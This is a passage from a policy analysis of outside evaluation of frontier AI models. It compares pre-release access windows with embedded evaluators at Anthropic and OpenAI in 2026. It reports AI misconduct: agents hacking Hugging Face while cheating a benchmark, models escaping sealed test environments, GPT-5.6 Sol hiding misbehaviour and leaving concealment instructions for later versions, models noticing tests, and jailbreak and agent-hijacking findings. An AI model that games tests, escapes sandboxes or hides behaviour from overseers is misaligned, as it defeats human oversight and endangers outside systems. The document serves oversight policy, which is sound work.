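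That split would also have shortened the delay to Sonnet 4.5. If UK AISI had received an earlier checkpoint on September 8 and the release candidate on September 22, Anthropic could have launched on October 6, one week late instead of three. This assumes that the September 22 version was the release candidate, which is not established. A usable earlier version may well have existed, because Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from "early testing" of a late snapshot. It is unclear how long before launch those conversations took place.

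### Leaks of designs and dangerous methods

Earlier and longer access gives outsiders more chances to leak something. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the work, and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published it. The paper is therefore probably closer to the industry's view than Charnock and colleagues' account.

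Hurel and colleagues find that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They sort the risks into seven kinds: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safety measures, accidental exposure, compromised passwords or keys, and access that persists. They also acknowledge a gap between publicly identified risks and those that are merely possible.

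Most of these risks depend more on the depth of access than on its length. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a model can't copy its weights, whether it has one week or four. If it also sees output probabilities, it may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues warn, but a determined team might manage that within a few days. Length matters more for stolen passwords, which work as long as the account is open, and for reconstruction, which gets easier with more queries. But the developer is about to sell access to the ordinary version of the model, so three more weeks of queries from one evaluator add little risk of reconstruction.

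A more serious concern is that dangerous methods could spread. An evaluator may learn how to get round a safeguard, or produce transcripts that mention particular pathogens. Someone could also misuse a helpful-only model directly, for example to plan a cyberattack. And an evaluator that works for several companies might accidentally tell one what it has learned about another.

Charnock and colleagues suggest controls from other industries. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, log everything the evaluator does, give each person only the access their job requires, and provide accounts that expire on an agreed date. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Newer techniques would let an outsider run tests without seeing the underlying data, but these are still too slow and awkward to use reliably at scale.

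Hurel and colleagues also recommend time-bound access, meaning access with an end date, which a window of 20 business days has. The security objection therefore justifies strict conditions, and perhaps refusing white-box access to an evaluator with weak security. It doesn't justify limiting an evaluator to five days instead of 20 when the company already trusts it with a helpful-only model.

### Too few people on both sides

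Controls like these take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may lack people with the right experience, or that those people may be busy. Longer windows also need more supervision. OpenAI's work with UK AISI shows the demand on staff, who had to build custom test configurations, attend the meetings and sort through the vulnerability reports.

Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms so that the parties don't have to negotiate each evaluation separately. They also want developers to provide a liaison. If the liaison worked full time, 15 extra business days would take about 120 hours, whereas OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns. The liaison would therefore add little work, but couldn't answer every question. In the weeks before a launch, an evaluator may need the same few engineers who are trying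 to finish the model. Earlier access would help with this too, because the evaluator could ask most of its questions before those weeks.

The objection that there are too few qualified evaluators is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology "remain scarce". Longer windows would make the shortage worse, since a team that spends four weeks on one model can't test another at the same time.

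According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released a total of at least 12 models between February 5 and June 9, 2026, counting Pro versions together with the models they belong to and leaving out mini, nano and open-weight versions. Testing 12 models for 20 business days each would have taken 240 business days. The period contained 89 weekdays, so each risk area would have needed three teams to test every model, even with perfect scheduling. If half of the 12 had qualified as minor updates with ten-day windows, two teams would have been just about enough.

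Shorter windows for minor updates are therefore important for evaluators as well as developers. The shortage still limits how many models can have a full outside evaluation, and a law requiring one for every release might produce a queue or many poor evaluations. But the shortage is a reason to choose carefully which models get four weeks, not a reason for a developer to cut short an evaluator that has the staff and wants to continue.

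Common standards may ease the shortage by making evaluations quicker to plan and easier to compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which aims to turn international standards into practical assessments. But standards don't train biologists to test AI models, so they will probably help only gradually.

### Whether internal tests are enough

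OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that automation had let it shorten its testing. A developer could also argue that its own staff know the model better than any outsider will after 20 days. The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal processes.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 supports part of this argument. Its researchers gave the model 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% its output stated that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers then suppressed various internal representations linked to the idea of being in a test. Suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehavior to as much as 8 or 9%, still below the roughly 11% for the older Sonnet 4. Suppressing random representations instead produced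 no misbehavior. This experiment needed deeper access than outside evaluators usually get.

Yet Anthropic used UK AISI's results to interpret its own. UK AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic took this as a sign that the ability might have existed since early in the later stages of training, and that the model had simply come to give it more weight. So even a very short outside evaluation added evidence that the internal one lacked.

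US CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, shows more directly what outsiders can add. US CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using them. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

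OpenAI's own testing had evidently missed this combination, and a quick evaluation would have missed it too or reported the flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, so acting on a serious finding doesn't always mean a long delay. Since automated tests can cover standard benchmarks, evaluators have good reason not to spend time repeating them, but people found this kind of attack because they kept looking after their first answer was reassuring.

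### Learning from release

Developers can also argue that some dangers become visible only once many people use a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after deployment, when many different adversaries try to break the system. Anthropic points out that a model handles far fewer queries in pre-release testing than in use. It gives the example of a model that inserts a security hole about once in every million times it writes code.

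By the formula used earlier, an evaluator would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour once. Even at 20,000 tokens a run and 1 million tokens a minute, this would take about 42 days of continuous testing, longer than the 28 calendar days in a typical 20-day window. Anthropic tested whether models could deliberately misbehave this rarely. In a simple simulation, none could do so reliably once the simulated deployment exceeded 1,000 requests. That result was reassuring about deliberate sabotage in 2025, but it provides little evidence about faults that are rare by accident.

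Developers are right that public use provides evidence no access window can, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6. But users bear the risk while the developer collects this evidence. US CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its red-teaming on the released system, so customers were already using the flawed product.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that rapid iteration features prominently in some leading companies' statements about managing AI risks. He wants companies to adopt imperfect safety practices early and improve them with experience, since waiting for mature ones could take decades. That is different from releasing models early, and it supports introducing a 20-day minimum now, with a review date, rather than waiting for proof that 20 is the right number.

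A staged release, like that of GPT-5.6, gets some of the benefit of public use at lower risk. It suits risks that appear only with many users and problems that the developer can fix quickly. It works less well for harm that one careless or malicious partner could cause. It fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't take them back after people download them, even if later evidence shows they are dangerous.

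### One rule for all competitors

A minimum window that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of delay. If every company launched three weeks later, each model would stay at the top of Epoch's index for as long as before, and only customers would be worse off, because they would wait longer for each model.

A common minimum would affect some developers more than others. By the calculation above, it would have delayed Sonnet 4.5 by three weeks but wouldn't have delayed GPT-5. A company that already gives early access would gain an advantage over one that doesn't. This might cause resentment, but it would also give the slower company a good reason to give evaluators its next model earlier.

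A national rule would not cover foreign competitors. Epoch AI's scores suggest that this mattered less in the spring of 2026 than developers might claim. Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 153.19 at its release in May 2026, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. A three-week delay would have cut that lead by about an eighth. This estimate is rough because the scores have wide margins of error and the lead can change.

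Some developers want a common system anyway. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national system in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced models. But the industry successfully resisted a 90-day government review, which suggests that developers who agree on a common system may not agree to a long testing period. Private contracts can't create a common rule unless several companies sign similar ones. A company could offer a minimum window that takes effect only when named rivals accept the same terms, though it would need legal advice on whether competition law allows this.

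### What company frameworks promise

A developer may respond that its safety framework already deals with outside testing. Such a framework states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Karnofsky describes these commitments as often fairly vague and explicitly preliminary. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework exploratory and expected it "to evolve significantly". If a company can rewrite its commitments at any time, they give an evaluator much less assurance than a contract would.

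Companies' frameworks differ, and so do their practices. Hurel and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found some companies fairly open while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. The current wording on outside testing in the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks remains unverified, including whether any of them commits the company to a set number of days. A negotiator should therefore check whether each framework requires the company to arrange outside testing before release, whether it sets a minimum period, and whether words such as "where appropriate" or "if we deem" leave the decision to the company.

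Regardless of what the frameworks contain, evaluators can start from the EU's Code of Practice with all of these companies except Meta, which has not signed it.

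## Standing access inside the company instead of a window

A minimum access window is measured back from a model's release date. Some evaluators and developers now doubt that release is the right starting point, because companies use their most capable models internally for some time before release and never release a few of them. Their alternative is the embedded evaluator, an outside team that works inside the developer for weeks or months and can see internal material.

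### What a window before release misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally hacked into the software company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models also escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. In both cases the harm came from a company's own testing, so a rule setting conditions for release would not have prevented it.

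A window tied to release also gives evaluators no time with a model that the developer holds back. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the earlier example clause, OpenAI would not have to give evaluators any access to this model, even if its own staff used it every day.

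Testing a finished model can't settle some questions, however long the window. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol explains why. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed such incidents and told METR about them. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches these problems would probably catch worse ones too. But if the next model misbehaves much less, its training may have made it more honest or taught it to avoid detection, and the two could look the same in a test. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how the company trained the model and what its monitoring recorded during training. METR called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm".

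During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming, and it wants outside teams to examine training runs as well. This would include intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

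Apollo also wants deeper access to the models. In its case for white-box access, written with the auditing institute AVERI, it cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. The model's text mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases, but its internal states showed unspoken awareness of one in 6.5%. An evaluator who could only read the text would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo therefore asks for a minimum that includes the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal states while it produces an answer. If the developer's own testers can suppress a model's sense of being in a test, external evaluators should be able to do the same, unless the developer shows that they don't need to.

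This is a good argument for deeper access, but a developer could provide all of that access within a 20-day window. Evaluators also don't always need a permanent team to examine internal records. METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed companies rather than single models, covered their most capable internal models, and used a design that METR can repeat periodically without waiting for a launch. A standing team adds the chance to find problems that the company hasn't noticed or hasn't thought to mention. In a periodic review, evaluators depend much more on the company to tell them where to look.

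### The pledges of September 2026

In a September 12 essay calling for slower progress on the most capable models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and OpenAI later said they should have "editorial independence".

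On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but admitted that the details were "still being worked out".

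On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists unanswered questions, including who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. A company could probably satisfy the accord with a short review of its paperwork, so the accord adds little to the promises Amodei and Altman had already made. It may even weaken those promises if companies treat it as the standard they have to meet.

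### Anthropic's terms

The companies' first negotiating positions fell short of these promises. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

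Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. On October 14, METR published its own proposed terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture.

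Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. These terms come from Anthropic's announcement, and how well they work won't be clear until a finding is disputed.

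METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in this tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's usual conditions bar developers from removing unfavourable findings, so it has accepted weaker publication rights in this closer arrangement. Anthropic said it would consider expanding those rights after the review. A negotiator should get a date for that decision, because a trial period without one can last indefinitely.

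### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

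The researchers said the stated reasons were a pretext and OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its staff.

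OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns". The company agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to discuss details of the dismissals, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

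The dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder whichever account is right. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. A contract for embedded evaluators should specify what employees may discuss with them and protect employees who speak in good faith, because cautious employees will probably say nothing otherwise.

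### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports.

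METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

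| Evaluator and developer | Team | Length | What the team can see | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Not known | Not known; investment planned over five years | Less than METR at this early stage | Anthropic | Weaker rights than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Not known | Internal systems, with three exclusions | METR | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
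| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved staff | Not known | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Not known | Not known | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR | Not known |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not known | 6 weeks, then about 8 more intended | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents; approved staff | Not known | No public results on internal-only models |
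| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not known | Not known | Model internals, including during training | Not known | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

The table lists METR as paying for its own work because METR takes no payment for risk assessments. It is unclear who can end any of the six arrangements early, but in practice the developer probably can, because it controls the accounts and the building.

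Four months is far longer than any window with a published length. Apollo's six researchers will have about 520 working days combined, compared with 120 for the same team in a 20-day window. But being inside a company doesn't guarantee enough time. When two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A contract for standing access therefore needs a minimum length, just as a contract for a window does.

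### How far this falls short of employee-level access

According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

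Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

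OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord, but they don't match what Altman promised, because an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to a colleague without asking the company first.

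Apollo's terms on publication are better than this criticism suggests. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This clause is worth copying because it gives refusal some downside for the developer.

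OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Even a thorough study of one training run may miss a problem that began in another.

### Who counts as independent

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to depend on it. On September 18, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions are that an evaluator not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, not have other significant business with one, and not accept payment that depends on its findings. The letter also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation,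 according to RBC-Ukraine, which reports that more than 200 people had signed by October.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic's payments to Accenture don't break the third condition as long as they don't depend on the results. METR seems to meet all three. But critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and these minimum conditions don't address personal ties.

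Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused, which suggests it is independent. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Such work can still make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on OpenAI.

The conditions also leave fewer qualified evaluators to choose from. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, because he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If companies stop embedded staff from working for a competitor, METR's six researchers at Anthropic can't help test OpenAI's next model. Standing access at one company could then reduce the time evaluators have for others.

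### Whether standing access can replace the window

The announced terms don't guarantee evaluators a set number of days with the final model or require launches to be delayed for them. METR's access at Anthropic probably includes release candidates, since the company's risk assessment teams need them. But evaluators with the same access as employees also have the same deadline, and Anthropic's own testers were short of time with Claude Opus 4.6.

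An embedded assessment may not coincide with a launch either. OpenAI's launches of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were 64 and 69 days apart. At that pace, a four-month assessment would overlap with at least one launch, but a six-week assessment could take place entirely between launches. Even Apollo's longer assessment covers only agreed models and periods, so a new release candidate might fall outside it.

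OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they don't replace SecureBio's tests of a new model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI distinguishes investigations that need "sustained, on-site work" from those that mainly evaluate released or soon-to-be-released models.

| Question | Standing access | Window with the final model |
|---|---|---|
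| Did training reward deception? | Yes, if the team can see training records | Rarely |
| What has the model done inside the company? | Yes, if the team can see incidents and talk to staff | No |
| Does the developer follow its own safety rules? | Yes, if this is within the agreed scope | No |
| How capable is the released version? | Partly, from earlier checkpoints | Yes, with enough elicitation |
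| Do the released safeguards resist attack? | Only if the team can attack the final configuration | Yes, for the attacks tried |

The GPT-5.5 evaluation shows why the last row matters. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model in only six hours of expert work, according to Transformer, but couldn't properly test OpenAI's fix. An embedded team might have learned about the fix earlier and seen how OpenAI tested it. An outside evaluator would still have had to attack the finished system, and even a few days might have been enough for a useful check.

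Standing access can reasonably replace part of the window. In the schedule set out earlier, about half of a 20-day evaluation goes on setup, early tests and elicitation. An embedded team can do much of this while the model is still in training, and would then need only the ten business days with the release candidate. A developer could fairly offer standing access in return for a shorter delay before launch. But this justifies a shorter window only for the embedded evaluator and the risks it covers, so METR's presence at Anthropic is no reason to give UK AISI or SecureBio fewer days.

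A contract for standing access should therefore give the team each release candidate on the day the developer's own testers get it, and keep the ten days before release. It should also cover models that the company uses internally but doesn't release. For these, a testing period could start when a model gets broad permissions inside the company, such as the ability to change code or use the internet without approval for each step. The developer could name these permissions in advance, since someone at the company has to grant them. This could answer developers' objection that internal use grows gradually and has no obvious starting date.

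If a developer will agree to only one kind of access, the better choice depends on what the evaluator is testing for. Guaranteed days with the final model and its safeguards are worth more for testing biological or cyber misuse, because customers will use that version. An evaluator looking for deception or sabotage should usually prefer standing access, as long as it can see training records, speak to staff privately and publish what it finds.
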